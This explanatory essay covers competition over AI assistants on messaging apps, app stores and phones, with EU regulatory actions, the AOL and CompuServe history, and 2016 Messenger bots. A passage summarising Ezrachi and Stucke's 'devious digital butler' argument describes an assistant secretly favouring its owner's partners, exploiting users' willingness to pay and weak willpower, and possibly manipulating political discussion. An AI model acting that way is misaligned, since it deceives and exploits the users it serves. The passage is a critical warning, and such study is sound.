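# Walled gardens and control over AI assistants on messaging apps, app stores and phones

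## What a walled garden is and how it could extend to AI assistants

A walled garden is a service whose owner decides which outside products, content and people its users can reach through it. Apple's App Store, for example, offers a vast range of apps, all approved by Apple. The computing reference site TechTarget notes in *walled garden* that users can often leave such a service, but that leaving is more trouble than staying. Game consoles are another example. *Walled Gardens* (2025) describes how console makers attract players with exclusive titles, how more players attract more developers, and how players end up with hardware, friends and a library of games that they cannot easily take elsewhere. In the 1990s, AOL and CompuServe ran entire online services as walled gardens.

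The same issue now arises for AI assistants, meaning general-purpose conversational products such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI, rather than customer-service bots that only track parcels. Many people reach these assistants on a phone, through messaging apps, app stores and operating systems owned by a few companies. The owner of a messaging app decides which businesses and bots may exchange messages with its users, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software connect to another's service. The owner of an app store decides which apps people can install from it and on what commercial terms. The owner of the phone's operating system decides which assistant comes with the phone, which one opens when the user holds down a button, and which ones can work with the phone's other functions. Apple and Google each own an operating system and its main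 app store. Meta owns WhatsApp and Messenger but no major phone operating system, so its apps are subject to Apple's and Google's terms.

The worry is that these owners will favour their own assistants, shut out rivals and hold on to users.

### Network effects, switching costs and interoperability

Some services, such as messaging apps, become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Economists call this a network effect. Switching costs are what a user has to redo or give up when moving to a rival. Someone who changes banks has to redirect their salary and regular payments, and someone who changes phones may lose messages, photos and saved passwords.

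Tipping is the point after which a market moves to one supplier and is hard to win back. For example, two second-hand markets in a town can coexist for years, but once sellers start following buyers to the busier one, the other empties quickly, and lower fees may not bring sellers and buyers back. Self-preferencing is when a platform owner treats its own product better than rivals' products on that platform, as a supermarket might by putting its own cereal at eye level and the competing brand by the floor.

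Interoperability means that different companies' products work together. Horizontal interoperability lets rival services of the same kind exchange messages or data, as when a Gmail user writes to an Outlook user. Vertical interoperability lets outside products connect to a platform and use its functions, as when any maker's headphones pair with a phone. An outside AI assistant needs vertical interoperability to work inside a messaging app, so a rule that let Signal users write to WhatsApp users would not bring ChatGPT into WhatsApp.

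Openness can affect how a service is regulated. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, puts fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The email services Gmail and Outlook.com were big enough to qualify, but the European Commission left them out. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the law's first years, explains that it did so because they run on open standards, which are technical specifications that anyone may implement, and were not an important gateway between businesses and users.

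Connecting rival services does not always help the smaller one. *DMA Horizontal and Vertical Interoperability Obligations* (Bourreau, 2022) gives the standard argument that connected rivals share the network effect, so they have to compete on quality instead of size. It also presents a model, built by Bourreau and the economist Jan Krämer, in which requiring services to connect backfires. Without a connection, a better newcomer survives at first because people use it alongside the big service. If the two connect, people no longer need both, and the newcomer may never grow large enough to displace the incumbent. This result is theoretical, and the project behind the paper had support or input from Apple, Google and Meta, as well as from regulators and smaller firms.

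### The capture argument, step by step

The argument that walled gardens will capture AI assistants has five steps:

1. People stay on an app because their contacts are there.
2. An assistant placed inside the app reaches them at almost no cost.
3. The app's owner sets the terms for rival assistants.
4. Use builds up history and memory that make leaving costly.
5. The market tips.

Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's head of competition policy, made a version of this argument in June 2026, when the Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said that Meta appeared to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out rivals, and that the market "could have tipped" before an ordinary investigation ended.

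Contacts keep people in an app only if those contacts are hard to reach elsewhere, and often they are not. Bourreau cites a 2021 survey in Germany in which 75% of messaging users had more than one app, and 61% used apps from more than one company. Economists call this multihoming. It weakens an app's hold but doesn't end it, since a person can keep three messengers and still open one of them forty times a day. Bourreau also cites a study by European telecoms regulators in which 84% of EU consumers named apps owned by Meta as their main messaging apps. Frequent use is enough for the capture argument, even if people are free to leave.

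The owner can put an assistant in front of those users without advertising it or asking them to download an app or open a new account. Evidence from web browsers suggests that this placement strongly affects whether people use it. After the DMA led Apple and Google to show users a list of browsers in random order, the small browser Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France, according to figures that the European Commission took from published reports and the browser's maker. A small product needs few new users to show a high growth rate, but some people who had stayed with the default did switch when asked to choose.

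The evidence on assistants supports the argument less well. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 adult users of AI assistants in the United States in June 2026. About 77% had heard of Meta AI, 21% had used it in the past month, and 0.6% made it their main assistant. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Zou works at the company Profound and recruited respondents through an online panel, and the result might differ in countries where nearly everyone uses WhatsApp. Even so, Meta's wide reach had led to very little regular reliance on its assistant. Gemini fits the capture argument better. Google can distribute it through Android, and people who used Gemini as their main assistant were the least likely to spread their tasks over several assistants.

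An owner can control rivals' terms without banning them outright. Charging a fee that its own assistant doesn't pay, approving rivals slowly or withholding a function can have a similar effect. But the owner has this power only if rivals have no equally good way to reach users. ChatGPT clearly has one, since 86% of Zou's respondents had used it in the past month even though OpenAI owns neither a major messaging app nor a phone operating system. A small, little-known assistant is in a much weaker position and may depend on being available on services people already use. *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, predicts that the WhatsApp case will depend partly on whether rivals need the channel or would merely like to have it.

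Memory is the part of the argument that is new with AI. An assistant with two years of a person's questions, files and preferences needs less explanation than a new one. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that leaving means starting over, and that the loss is psychological as well as practical when the history includes confidences. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. It cites an estimate that moving usage to open models, which anyone can download and run, would save about $25 billion a year. The paper says customers who forgo that saving avoid migration costs and get reliability and integration, but it is unclear how much of the sum each accounts for.

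Other researchers see hardly any lock-in. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users rate chat assistants, says switching takes negligible effort because users need only open another browser tab. This is less true of relying on another assistant than of trying one. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but about 43% regularly gave different tasks to different assistants.

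Much therefore depends on whether users can take their history with them, which is sometimes possible. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes a tool that imports a user's past sessions and settings from Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product. But those files are on the user's own computer, where a rival's software can read them, while a consumer assistant's memory is usually on its provider's servers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents, systems that take actions for a user, will do the work of switching, which would remove any lock-in that comes only from the effort involved. The agent would still need permission to fetch the data. EU law gives users of the designated platforms a right to move their data, yet the European Commission counts only "thousands" of people using the tools, on services that typically have at least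 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some respondents to its review asked for the data-sharing duties to cover chatbot histories as well.

The weakest part of the argument is that the market for assistants will tip towards one supplier. Messaging tips because people need to use the same app as their contacts, but a friend's choice of assistant makes little difference to one's own. Assistants would need a different feedback loop to tip. An assistant with more users might learn more from them, attract more developers, or leave its rivals too little revenue to keep up. Steptoe describes the Commission's concern in roughly this way, saying that early access to a channel like WhatsApp may decide which assistants gain users and data. So far the American market is concentrated but has not gone to one supplier. Zou found that Claude, the main assistant of only 7% of users, took a third of coding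 tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* found average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek within 0.02 points of each other on a five-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with the leader's data giving it a lead that rivals can't close. But if people find the leading assistants about equally good, quality gives them little reason to leave whichever one is easiest to reach.

### An invented example

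In a hypothetical example, 100 people want an AI assistant, and 80 of them use the same messaging app. Assistant A is built into the app and available nowhere else. Assistant B is just as good, but it needs a separate download, which only one person in ten completes. Anyone who has both is equally likely to use either.

Ten people download B: eight who use the app and two who do not. Of those eight, four choose each assistant. The other 72 app users have only A. So A ends up with 76 people and B with six, a ratio of almost thirteen to one, even though the two products are equally good. The remaining 18 people, who don't use the app, have no assistant.

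If the app admits B on equal terms, all 80 app users can reach both assistants, and 40 choose each. B keeps its two users outside the app and is now slightly ahead. The table adds three variations.

| Situation | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stays outside; one in ten downloads it | 76 | 6 | 18 |
| B enters the app on equal terms | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| B enters, but A has the better position and three in four app users take it | 60 | 22 | 18 |
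| B enters late, when half of A's 76 users have too much history to reconsider | 57 | 25 | 18 |
| B stays outside, but is so well known that nine in ten download it | 44 | 54 | 2 |

Access without equal treatment recovers less than half of the ground that B lost. Late access does little better, which is why regulators who accept the capture argument want to act quickly. The last row shows the sceptic's case, that a famous assistant can win from outside the walled garden. The whole result depends on how many people download the assistant, and that number differs enormously between ChatGPT and a start-up.

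### The case for closed systems

Owners have good reasons to keep control, most obviously security. TechTarget lists protection from harmful content and malware among the reasons for walled gardens, and an assistant that can read messages or operate a phone could do more damage than an ordinary app. Control also helps limit spam. A channel that any company's software can use to message people for free will attract bulk senders, and checks on senders, message limits and fees all keep the volume down. Quality can also be more consistent when one company controls the device, the software and the store, because it can test them together and users know whom to blame when something breaks.

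Standardisation also has a drawback. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warns in its discussion paper *Mandated interoperability in digital markets* that a duty to interoperate could entrench designs that are not yet mature where technology is changing quickly. This could well apply to AI assistants, because they are still changing quickly.

A company that spends years building a network may also reasonably expect to decide who uses it and at what price. If it has to share the network with competitors for free, the next company may not build one. Meta made this argument after the WhatsApp order. In a statement quoted by Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, it complained that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. Courts have long given weight to the incentive to invest.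 Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, explains that they have generally made a dominant firm share a facility it built for its own needs only when strict conditions are met. The Commission answered that Meta had built this channel for outsiders and had already chosen to let them in.

These reasons support some restrictions much better than others. Security can justify vetting every assistant, including the owner's, and switching off those that fail, but it is a poor explanation for a rule that excludes every rival, however safe. Spam can justify a limit or a charge on bulk messages, but an assistant that only replies when a user writes to it is not sending spam. The investment argument is harder to dismiss because it would justify a fee even for a safe rival, but it doesn't settle how large the fee can be before it works as a ban.

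### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

The European cases mainly use two legal routes. Under competition law, chiefly Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission must prove that a company dominates a particular market and has abused that position, and the company may defend its conduct as objectively justified. The Commission usually acts after the event and takes years, but it can impose a temporary order during the investigation, known as interim measures, if it shows an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The DMA sets duties in advance. They apply once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a service, normally because the company has either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the service has at least 45 million monthly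 users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The duties are fixed and bind the company whatever effect its conduct has on a given market, but they may not cover new kinds of conduct. Steptoe notes that no DMA duty properly fitted the exclusion of AI assistants from WhatsApp, since the messaging duty covers rival messaging services, so the Commission used competition law. For Android it could use the DMA, which already requires gatekeepers to open operating systems to outside products. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, another law firm's commentary, reports that in July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants equal access to features on Android devices, with most of the changes due by August 2027.

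## AOL and CompuServe: closed online services and the open web

CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL were the best-known consumer online services in the United States in the early 1990s. Each had its own software, content and rules, and at first members of one could not email members of another. No regulator ordered them to open up in those years, but by the end of the decade most of these barriers were gone. People who fear that AI assistants will end up in walled gardens cite this history as a warning, but it could equally suggest that walled gardens don't last.

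### What a subscriber got

CompuServe started out renting computer time to businesses and opened a service for home users in 1979. Prodigy (a venture of IBM and the retailer Sears) and the company that became AOL followed in the 1980s. A subscriber used a modem to dial the company's central computers, usually through a local number, and everything on the screen came from those computers. According to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's *Battle of the Networks* (2008), a CompuServe member in 1983 could read the Associated Press news feed, chat by typing in a group modelled on CB radio, email other members, post on bulletin boards and play simple multiplayer games. By 1996, CompuServe had over 2,000 content areas and about 900 forums, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (1996), an annual report to investors.

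The company that ran an online service decided what it offered. According to *A Net Before the Web, Part 3*, Jeff Wilkins, who ran CompuServe, began looking at the end of 1979 for information and applications that members couldn't create for themselves. Outsiders with an idea for a new service needed CompuServe's approval, even if they knew how to program its machines. A few online services let members write and run their own programs, but soon stopped other members from using those programs. Zittrain notes that CompuServe's main functions hardly changed between 1984 and 1994, while its membership grew from 100,000 to almost two million. The owners also controlled what members could post. Prodigy, which wanted to be known as a family service, deleted more messages than CompuServe did.

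Zittrain speculates that the companies may have kept outside programmers out because they feared a badly written or malicious program would crash a computer that every member shared, or because they thought all the important applications already existed. CompuServe and its rivals served most people better than FidoNet, a volunteer network of home computers that passed messages along by telephone, because they were more reliable and easier to use. A wrong number in FidoNet's directory could make a computer call a stranger every two minutes at four in the morning.

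The walls between online services made email more expensive and less convenient for members. According to *Protocols for Profit* (Haigh, 2007), someone in the 1980s who wanted to write to people on both CompuServe and GEnie, a smaller service, had to pay for both, learn two sets of commands and dial each one every day to check for messages.

### How the owners made money

Most of the money came from time spent online. According to America Online's annual report, *Form 10-K* (1996), members paid $9.95 a month for five hours and $3.50 for each further hour until the end of 1994. AOL then cut the hourly charge to $2.95. Someone who spent an hour a day online would have paid about $97 a month at the old rate and $84 at the new one.

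Few people used it that much. According to notes on the industry kept at Columbia University, two thirds of members stayed within their five hours in May 1996, and the average member paid $18 a month. If so, the other third paid about $34 each and brought in more than 60% of the subscription income. AOL therefore depended on its heaviest users, who had the most to gain from a cheaper service.

Outside partners also brought in money. Newspapers and games kept members online while the services charged by the hour, and shops and advertisers would pay to reach those members. CompuServe intended its Electronic Mall to be the only place where outside shops could sell to its subscribers. AOL had alliances with The New York Times, Newsweek and ABC, and its members could order flowers from 1-800-Flowers or CDs from Tower Records. In the year to June 1996, merchandise, advertising, transaction fees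 and other income outside subscriptions made up about 9% of AOL's $1.1 billion revenue. AOL told investors that this income generally had higher margins and that the company wanted to rely on it more.

### How the walls came down

Email was the first part of the closed online services to connect to the internet. In 1989, ten years after CompuServe launched its home service, CompuServe and MCI Mail, a paid email service, began exchanging messages with the internet and with each other. AOL and GEnie followed in 1992, although AOL's PC version could not handle messages longer than eight kilobytes. The owners had good reason to connect, because outside email made a subscription more useful and they could still keep their other content for members.

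Many governments had backed a different email standard, X.400. It had more features than internet email, including receipts and protection against forged addresses, but the systems built on it were expensive and an address could have as many as seven coded fields. Internet email was crude and simple, and other networks could easily build a gateway to it. Haigh recounts that by the mid-1990s almost everyone with an email account could reach everyone else. The simplicity of internet email later made spam hard to stop.

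The web then ended the owners' control over content. The internet had developed as a publicly funded research network, and after it began taking commercial traffic in 1991, anyone could publish there without asking AOL or CompuServe. Ordinary home computers still had trouble connecting. Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department at the University of Tasmania, wrote Trumpet Winsock, a program that let Windows PCs reach the internet over a telephone line. He let people try it free and asked them to pay $25 if they kept using it. Web browsers made the internet easier to explore, and Microsoft built Winsock's function into later versions of Windows 95. Shops found it simpler to open a website than to negotiate a place on a closed service, and CompuServe's Electronic Mall disappeared.

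Surveys by Pew Research Center (1996) found that 73% of Americans who went online had used the web by September 1996, up from 21% in June 1995. The number of people subscribing to internet access providers, which sold a connection without a closed service, had doubled. Some of the big online services lost subscribers, but AOL kept growing.

The new providers mainly competed on price. According to Rose's *Keyword*, they offered unlimited access for $19.95 a month or less and went after AOL members whose monthly bills were $100 or more. Ted Leonsis, a senior AOL executive, had told the magazine Internet Underground that regional internet providers were no threat: "I don't think that is a good business." In July 1996 AOL introduced a plan with 20 hours for $19.95. In December it removed the limit and charged everyone that price.

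AOL was not ready for the jump in use at the end of 1996. Members spent 45 million hours on the service in September and 102 million in December, according to the Columbia notes, which quote The New York Times. The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* reports that AOL gained 1.24 million members in the last quarter of 1996, while its monthly revenue per member stayed at about $17. AOL therefore had to carry far more traffic without earning much more from each member. Members got busy signals, and many sued. In February 1997, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *An Online Comeback?*, AOL had to cut back its marketing, temporarily stop adding members and give some refunds.

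Before the flat price, an extra hour online brought AOL almost $3, but now it only added to AOL's costs unless another company paid to reach the member. The Motley Fool reported that AOL had announced deals with ABC News, The New York Times and Barnes & Noble, and a deal that let Tel-Save offer long-distance calls to AOL's members. Figures in *America Online Reports Record Year-End Results* (Fischer, 1997) put advertising and commerce income at about $80 million in the second quarter of 1997, or a sixth of AOL's revenue. Members could now go anywhere on the web, but a company that wanted a good position on AOL's own screens still had to make a deal with AOL.

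CompuServe did much worse. In 1996 it planned to move its service from its own technology to open internet standards, and it was already selling plain internet access under another name. But it lost subscribers, and in September 1997 its owner, the tax-preparation company H&R Block, agreed to sell it. The telecoms company WorldCom bought CompuServe for $1.2 billion in shares, kept its business network and passed the online service to AOL. The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* of the deal says AOL valued the service at about $250 million, roughly $100 per subscriber. The sale closed in early 1998.

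AOL declined as broadband spread. Cable and telephone companies sold fast, always-on connections over lines they owned, while AOL's main business was still dial-up. In 2001 it merged with Time Warner, a media group with a large cable business, but the merger did not save its subscription business. In 2006 AOL began giving away its email and much of its content to people who got their connection elsewhere. It ended dial-up in September 2025.

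The table shows subscribers in millions. The figures for about 1990 come from Haigh and those for 1995 are estimates in Internet Underground.

| Year | CompuServe | Prodigy | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1995 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1996 | 3.2 | – | 6.2 |
| 1997 | 2.6 | – | 8.6 |
| 1999 | About 2 | 0.2 (original closed service) | Over 15 |
| 2002 | – | – | About 27 (United States) |
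| 2015 | – | – | About 2 (United States) |

### Open standards, prices and broadband

AOL kept growing as the open web spread, contrary to the common account that the web killed it. It had 6.2 million subscribers in June 1996, when the web was already spreading fast, and more than quadrupled that number afterward. Open standards did end the closed service as a product. Once any website could reach any user and any email account could reach any other, a private collection of content and contacts was no longer worth much on its own. But AOL could still sell people an easy way to get online.

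Price seems to have mattered more than the web itself in deciding which companies kept their customers. AOL already included web access in its normal hourly charge, so members only had to leave if they wanted cheaper access. AOL acknowledged that it was keeping fewer of its members in 1996, and blamed the growing number of competitors, their unlimited plans and its own recruitment of less committed customers. CompuServe shrank while AOL grew, although both faced the same web and the same cheap providers, so the web alone can't explain the difference. AOL's marketing and ease of use probably contributed, as well as its price. It spent more than $300 million on the free CDs that carried its software, according to Lillington's Irish Times column *We often don't notice the walls around our pretty internet playgrounds*.

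But low prices depended partly on open standards. An internet provider didn't have to buy news, build forums or negotiate with shops, because other people put all that on the web. Haigh also notes that the internet had no built-in way to bill people for what they used. That would have put off a commercial network designer, but it suited a business that charged one monthly fee. Without the open network, AOL might have had no cheap providers to match.

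Broadband took away AOL's internet access business, which it still had after its content had lost most of its value. On a telephone line, AOL competed with any company that had a number to dial. A cable company owned the line into the house and could sell the internet connection itself, which left AOL with little to add. Even before that, AOL had trouble keeping subscribers. According to notes at Columbia University, more than 3% of them left every month, or over eight million a year, which implies that AOL had more than 20 million subscribers. It had to recruit new ones constantly to stay that large.

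### Who compares AI assistants with AOL

David Souter compared digital assistants with CompuServe and AOL in a column for the Association for Progressive Communications, written when the leading assistants were Siri, Cortana and Amazon's Echo. Souter thought an assistant from Apple, Google or Amazon would become just as powerful a "one-stop shop", and that people would come to depend on its maker's other services. If someone asked it to book a taxi or a restaurant, Souter expected it to use a company its maker owned or had invested in, and thought small local firms would probably lose out. Souter expected a few large companies to compete with each other and keep newcomers out, rather than a single monopoly.

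In ruk.ca's *I think you've got the wrong assistant, Peter*, programmer Peter Rukavina describes living with five voice assistants that couldn't work together. A Google Home speaker could not send a text message, although the Android phone beside it could, using Google's assistant. Functions he had written for the speaker did not work on the phone. He called this "Compuserve 2.0" and wanted all assistants to use open standards, so that Siri could ask a Google device to close the garage door.

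In December 2025, the writer John Battelle applied the comparison to AI chatbots on the site Battelle Media. The investor Fred Wilson had likened OpenAI to the start-up Netscape and Google to Microsoft, which used its control of Windows to overtake Netscape's early lead in web browsers. Battelle asked whether Wilson was off by a decade, and whether OpenAI, Claude and Gemini were closer to CompuServe, AOL and Microsoft's online service, MSN, which all connected poorly to anything outside their own services. He thought chatbots had the same problem, because they could write an essay but couldn't buy anything on a site that blocked automated visitors, as nearly all commercial sites did. Even a more capable agent would need access to those sites, and Battelle argued that the shopping agents AI companies had already announced didn't work because the sites blocked them.

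The two comparisons imply different losers. If OpenAI is like Netscape, it loses to a company with better distribution, which may be just as closed. If it is like AOL, all the closed assistants eventually lose to a more open system. Battelle suggests that the internet itself may need a new design, but doesn't otherwise say what that system would be.

### How well the comparison holds

AI assistants on phones and messaging apps resemble AOL and CompuServe in some ways. AOL sold the convenience of a single way into online services, and it worked hard to put its software in front of people. PC makers including IBM, Apple and Compaq installed it on new machines, and Microsoft agreed to give it an icon on the Windows 95 desktop. An assistant that comes with a phone or a messaging app has the same advantage. AOL also chose which news and shops its members saw first, much as the company that owns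 an assistant can choose which taxi firm it calls. A developer who needs Meta's permission to put an assistant in WhatsApp is in a similar position to a programmer who wanted to run a new service on CompuServe.

The biggest difference from today's phones is that AOL and CompuServe controlled neither the telephone line nor the computer. A member who wanted to try the open internet could install Winsock and dial another number on the same line, and AOL could not stop them. Apple and Google control the phone's operating system and its main app store, so a rival assistant has to reach most users through a company it competes with. The nearest equivalent in the 1990s was Microsoft. AOL reportedly agreed to build its browser on Microsoft's Internet Explorer in exchange for a place in Windows, which suggests how much even the largest online service needed the owner of the operating system. The United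 States government brought an antitrust case against Microsoft in 1998.

Meta's advantage is people's contacts, and AOL had less of a hold here too. Members had friends in its chat rooms and on its Buddy Lists, which showed who was online, but from 1992 they could leave and still email those friends. AOL kept its instant messaging closed for longer, which led to a regulatory fight. Even open email discouraged switching somewhat. Haigh notes that many people stayed with their first internet provider after finding a better one, because changing their email address was a nuisance. An assistant's memory could also discourage people from switching, even if every assistant used the same open standards.

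The web also arrived before most people had chosen a service. Only 14% of American adults went online from work, school or home in June 1995, and 22% in September 1996, according to Pew Research Center. Most web users had never been on AOL, so the web could grow without drawing them away from it. A new messaging app today has to attract people who already have years of contacts and group chats elsewhere.

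Today's outside assistants have one advantage over the early internet providers because people no longer have to discover the open web, as they did in 1995. Anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT or Claude, on a phone or a computer, without Meta's permission, and the web is now the ordinary alternative to an assistant inside an app. AOL's history is therefore a weak guide to whether a famous assistant will be shut out. It is more relevant to functions that a website can't offer, such as answering inside a group chat or opening when someone holds down a button on the phone.

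### Whether closed services fall on their own

There is a respectable case for leaving walled gardens alone. CompuServe connected its email and AOL offered the web because customers wanted these services and competitors had them, not because anyone ordered them to. Governments that backed X.400 picked the wrong standard, and AOL's executives misjudged the threat from small internet providers. A regulator in 1992 could easily have spent years making the online services share their forums with each other, just before the web made those forums much less important.

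But doing so "on their own" took a long time. CompuServe's members waited a decade for outside email, and even longer for the web. A similar delay could matter a great deal for AI assistants if early access helps decide which ones survive. The openness also didn't last. Lillington recalls thinking that AOL's decline had proved the critics of walled gardens right, and then seeing new ones emerge in social networks and Apple's devices. Zittrain (2008), in *The Rise and Stall of the Generative Net*, had already warned that a more powerful generation of closed networks and devices was "waiting for round two".

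Government had also intervened earlier, elsewhere in the system. The internet's researchers relied on a modest amount of government money, which Zittrain puts at tens of millions of dollars between 1970 and 1990. More importantly, American regulators and courts had already opened the telephone network. AT&T used to control what customers could attach to their phones. It tried to stop the sale of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic funnel that kept conversations private, and the Federal Communications Commission sided with it in 1955. An appeals court overturned that decision. The commission itself ruled against AT&T in a later case about the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network.

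Those rulings let outside companies sell modems, which all the services described here, including CompuServe and AOL, depended on. If AT&T had won, it could have decided when and how people used telephone lines for data. The remedy was vertical interoperability. AT&T could still refuse equipment that harmed the network, but it couldn't refuse a device just because somebody else had made it.

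## Facebook Messenger bots in 2016 and the first warnings

In April 2016, Facebook opened its Messenger app to bots run by outside businesses, without any regulator requiring it to. Bots are software accounts that users talk to inside a messaging app. Messenger had 900 million monthly users, and many people in the technology industry expected bots to replace a large share of phone apps. They didn't, and within a year Facebook was letting developers build bots that users couldn't type to. But the excitement led several writers to warn about what the owner of a popular assistant could do with it, and their warnings fit today's assistants better than the bots of 2016.

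### How a Messenger bot worked

In *Messenger Platform at F8* (2016), Facebook's head of messaging, David Marcus, announced a new Send/Receive API. When someone wrote to a bot, Messenger passed the message through this API to a computer run by the bot's developer. The developer's program sent a reply back the same way, as text, a picture or a panel with buttons. Developers could use software from Wit.ai, a start-up that Facebook had bought in 2015, to try to identify what users wanted when they wrote in ordinary sentences, so that the program could pick a suitable reply.

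Most bots did one job. Mark Zuckerberg's first examples were a bot that delivered CNN's news and one that sold flowers for 1-800-Flowers, which had sold through AOL twenty years earlier.

Facebook reviewed each bot before letting it onto Messenger and decided how people would find it. Users could search for it in Messenger, scan a code or tap an advertisement in their Facebook feed that opened a conversation. Facebook was also testing sponsored messages, and it let users mute or block any business. Some of this control was clearly needed to limit spam.

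Kik, a Canadian messaging company, had opened a "bot shop" a week earlier. Griffith (2016), in *Kik Launches a ‘Bot Shop’*, reported that the shop started with bots from 16 partners, including Sephora and H&M, and that other developers could add their own without dealing with Kik directly. Kik's chief executive, Ted Livingston, said that "chat apps are the new browsers and bots are the new websites." Kik had 275 million registered users, including people who had stopped using it.

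### A way around the app stores

Developers had good reasons to want an alternative to apps. To reach both iPhone and Android users, a developer had to build two versions of an app, get them into two stores and persuade people to download them. A bot ran on the developer's own computer, so one version could serve everyone on Messenger, and the developer could change it without sending out an update. Users had nothing to install and no account to create. Griffith noted that developers could also move a finished bot to Slack, Telegram or Kik within minutes, which should have made them less dependent on any one messaging app.

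But people still got Messenger from Apple's and Google's stores, and bot developers now needed Facebook's approval too. SlashData's *Look Ma, no apps, just messages* (2016), published two months before the launch, welcomed bots as cheaper and quicker to build than apps. It also warned that developers would be moving from Apple's and Google's walled gardens into Facebook's. Facebook would control which bots people discovered, which it recommended and how they made money.

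Users could become dependent as well. *Facebook Bets Big on Bots with Messenger Platform*, a student case study from Harvard's D3 Institute, argued that the more people could do inside one messaging app, the harder it would be for them to leave. It pointed to WeChat, the Chinese messaging app in which people also shop and send payments.

### Assistants that choose for their users

The journalist Dieter Bohn was more worried about how assistants choose between suppliers. Net neutrality campaigners had feared that cable companies would sell access to websites in packages, like television channels. In The Verge's *The internet bundle is already here*, Bohn argued that Siri, Alexa, Google Now, Microsoft's Cortana and Facebook's assistant M were creating their own packages. Siri offered results from Yelp, for example, and Alexa played radio from TuneIn. App makers had to prepare their content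 separately for each assistant, and none of the companies said publicly how its assistant decided what to show. Bohn imagined Alexa recommending *The Hunger Games* because of a chain of deals between Amazon, Microsoft's search engine and the film's studio. He wanted common technical standards, and he wanted companies to explain how their assistants made such choices.

The technology blog Pixel Envy objected that Bohn was holding assistants to a standard that Google's search engine had never met. Google kept its ranking methods secret, and staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had found that it automatically placed some of its own services above rivals'. The objection to Bohn's comparison is fair, but Google's record makes the worry about assistants more plausible, because a company in this position had already favoured itself. An assistant may also name only one option, instead of the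 several on a page of search results.

Two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi at Oxford and Maurice Stucke at the University of Tennessee, made a broader argument in their August 2016 paper *Is Your Digital Assistant Devious?*. They summarised it in *The Rise of the Machines* on Oxford Law Blogs. They compared an assistant to a "digital butler" who works for someone else. People would first give it small household tasks, then let it choose their news and shopping. As they relied on it more, they would search the web and compare prices less, and so know less about what else was available.

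The butler's owner would learn roughly the most each person was willing to pay and when their willpower was weak, and could time and price its offers accordingly. It could recommend products from its own partners and make other sellers harder to find. If a customer found an independent shop anyway, the assistant could interrupt with a special offer from a partner. Ezrachi and Stucke thought that competition might not correct any of this, because a popular assistant would collect more data and become harder to challenge. They added that an assistant people relied on for news could manipulate political discussion.

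In *How Digital Assistants Can Harm our Economy, Privacy, and Democracy* (2017), Stucke and Ezrachi predicted that assistants would largely escape the attention of competition authorities. The European Commission has since acted against Meta and Google, but over rival assistants' access to their platforms rather than what an assistant recommends.

### Why the bots disappointed people

By March 2017 developers had built more than 34,000 Messenger bots, but few people used them. MarTech's *Inside chatbots’ year of growing pains* cites a November 2016 survey in which about 78% of American adults had never heard of chatbots. Its reporter had tried Poncho, a weather bot, on the day it launched. The bot prompted the reporter for a home location but did not recognise "Venice, ca", a postcode or "California". It recognised the seventh attempt, "Los Angeles".

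Poncho launched without any AI for interpreting language. Its makers added Wit.ai's software within weeks, and the bot improved, but the technology was still weak in all bots. In February 2017 Digiday's *Drop it like it’s bot* reported that Facebook's bots could handle only 30% of requests without human help. The press got this figure second-hand, and it is unclear which bots or requests it covered. Everlane, a clothing retailer and one of the first companies on Messenger, had just dropped its bot and gone back to email.

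Marcus had already conceded part of this in September 2016. Engadget's *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'* (2016) quotes him saying that what Facebook first offered wasn't good enough to replace ordinary apps. Facebook had given developers only two weeks to build the first bots.

Developers also blamed the platform. In *Bot Check-In*, Slow Ventures' review of 2016, an investor with a stake in an assistant called Fin wrote that Messenger was "too locked down" and gave new bots too few ways to reach people. An executive at a digital agency told MarTech that discovery was the biggest challenge. These complaints fit SlashData's warning, since users had little chance of finding a bot that Facebook didn't promote.

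Kik offers a rough comparison because it promoted bots much more than Messenger did. It featured over 200 of its 20,000 bots in its shop and let people bring a bot into a group chat by typing its name. Promotion evidently helped some bots. Users exchanged more than 1.2 million messages with an American Music Awards bot that Kik featured across its app. But Kik's users were young and mainly wanted games and light entertainment, so their use of bots didn't show that bots could replace banking or travel apps.

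Slow Ventures argued that nobody could separate the effects of poor distribution from those of poor software. Platforms had little reason to promote bots that didn't work, and developers with few users couldn't learn enough to improve them. This is probably right for any single bot, but the software seems to have been the bigger problem overall. According to the same review, Amazon's assistant platform also disappointed developers that year, and no company had good enough tools for building bots that understood ordinary speech. More promotion on Messenger would mostly have led more people to try bots that worked poorly, such as Poncho.

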